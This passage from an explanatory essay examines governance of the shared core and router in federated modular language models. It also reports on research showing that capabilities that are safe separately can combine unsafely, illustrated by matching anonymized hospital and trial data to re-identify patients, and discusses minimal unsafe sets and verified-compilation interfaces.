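where r_i is the expert's row, x is the incoming vector and b_i is a negative bias. If someone set the bias to −1.5 for both private experts in the example, the drug maker's would score 0.5 and stay in use, while the hospital group's would score −0.5 and lose to the public expert. The same setting for everyone would silence one contributor without changing any of the parameters in its expert.

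With GRAM, it is clear who has these powers. The method is for a single developer that trains the whole model and decides which customers get which modules. For a federation, the answer is open, and each option has a drawback:

- The contributors could freeze the core and the router for good. Nobody could then misuse them, but nobody could fix their errors or teach them new medicine either.
- They could require everyone's consent to any change. One contributor could then hold up an update that all the others need.
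- They could hand the core to a neutral body, such as a regulator or a non-profit. The contributors would then have to trust that body much as the drug maker had to trust the hospital group.

The choice becomes more important as the model gets better at combining knowledge. When Roland and colleagues let the core learn more from the modules' data, the model performed better and the switches removed less. That change would also move authority from the contributors to whoever governs the core. Political federations face a similar problem, since the more their members do together, the more power the central government tends to have.

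### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Even if the core is well governed, rules on the parts may not prevent what the contributors want to prevent, because systems that are safe individually can be harmful in combination.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this problem by representing a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, certain capabilities together make another one possible. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F.

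Suppose the contributors forbid the system to identify patients in the drug maker's trials. The hospital group's part can list treatments by town and date, and the drug maker's part can list each trial patient's side effects by town and date, both without names. Neither list identifies anyone alone, but someone with both lists and a little local knowledge could match them and work out who took part. Let u₁ and u₂ stand for the two parts and f for identifying a patient, with the single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂} are both safe, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f} is not.

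This proves that joining safe sets can produce an unsafe one. It can happen only when some rules have more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, the combined system could reach only what one of its parts could already reach. Rules with joint conditions seem to be common. Spera found steps with joint conditions in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs in which software agents used several tools. The same research team processed all of these runs, so the figure still needs an independent check.

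Spera also gives a test for groups of any size. A combination is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. If the contributors had a list of these sets, they could quickly check each new member against it. They could also quickly check whether a given set belongs on the list, by computing its closure and then the closure with each capability removed in turn, but there can be far too many sets to list. If a forbidden capability requires 30 others, and each of those can be supplied by either of its own two further capabilities, there are over a billion minimal unsafe sets. A companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that these rules are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logic language for databases. Existing database methods can therefore update part of the safety analysis when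 a rule changes, instead of starting again.

Spera works at Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods. Spera acknowledges that the basic observation is not new and that computer-security researchers have long studied how people combine permissions to gain more access than they should have. The paper's claim that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns is wrong, as its own proof shows. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ lets the system reach one more item, but then adding u₂ lets it reach two more. This error doesn't affect the test for combinations.

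For a federation, the assumptions matter more. Someone has to write down the rules in advance, and nobody might think of matching towns and dates, just as nobody thought of grapefruit juice. Learning the rules from recorded runs could take a lot of data. Spera's estimate of how many runs would be enough grows with n^(2k), where n is the number of capabilities and k is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For 100 capabilities and three conditions, n^(2k) is a trillion, before allowing for the accuracy required. The number actually needed might be much lower, but nobody has a list of a trained network's capabilities to start from.

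The framework also assumes that adding capabilities can only make a system less safe, and removing them can only make it safer. This assumption works for keeping secrets, but not for giving warnings. If the drug maker withdraws its part, the system can no longer identify trial patients, but it also can't warn the doctor that the heart medicine will build up, which makes it more dangerous for the patient.

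Ordinary software offers a more hopeful precedent. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that safety carries over when verified program modules are joined, if they conform to safety interfaces at their boundaries. An interface specifies the conditions a module relies on from the others and the conditions it must meet in return. The proof for the combined program doesn't depend on how engineers verified each module, so different teams can use different methods.

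The contributors could try to copy this when they divide the thinking among separate calls. Software that accepts only a percentage from the drug maker's model is already a simple interface. No town or date would leave the company's computers, so nobody could match the lists through that model. But inside a network, the parts share the residual stream, where any direction might carry a patient's town along with the effect on the enzyme, and nobody knows how to write an interface for that.
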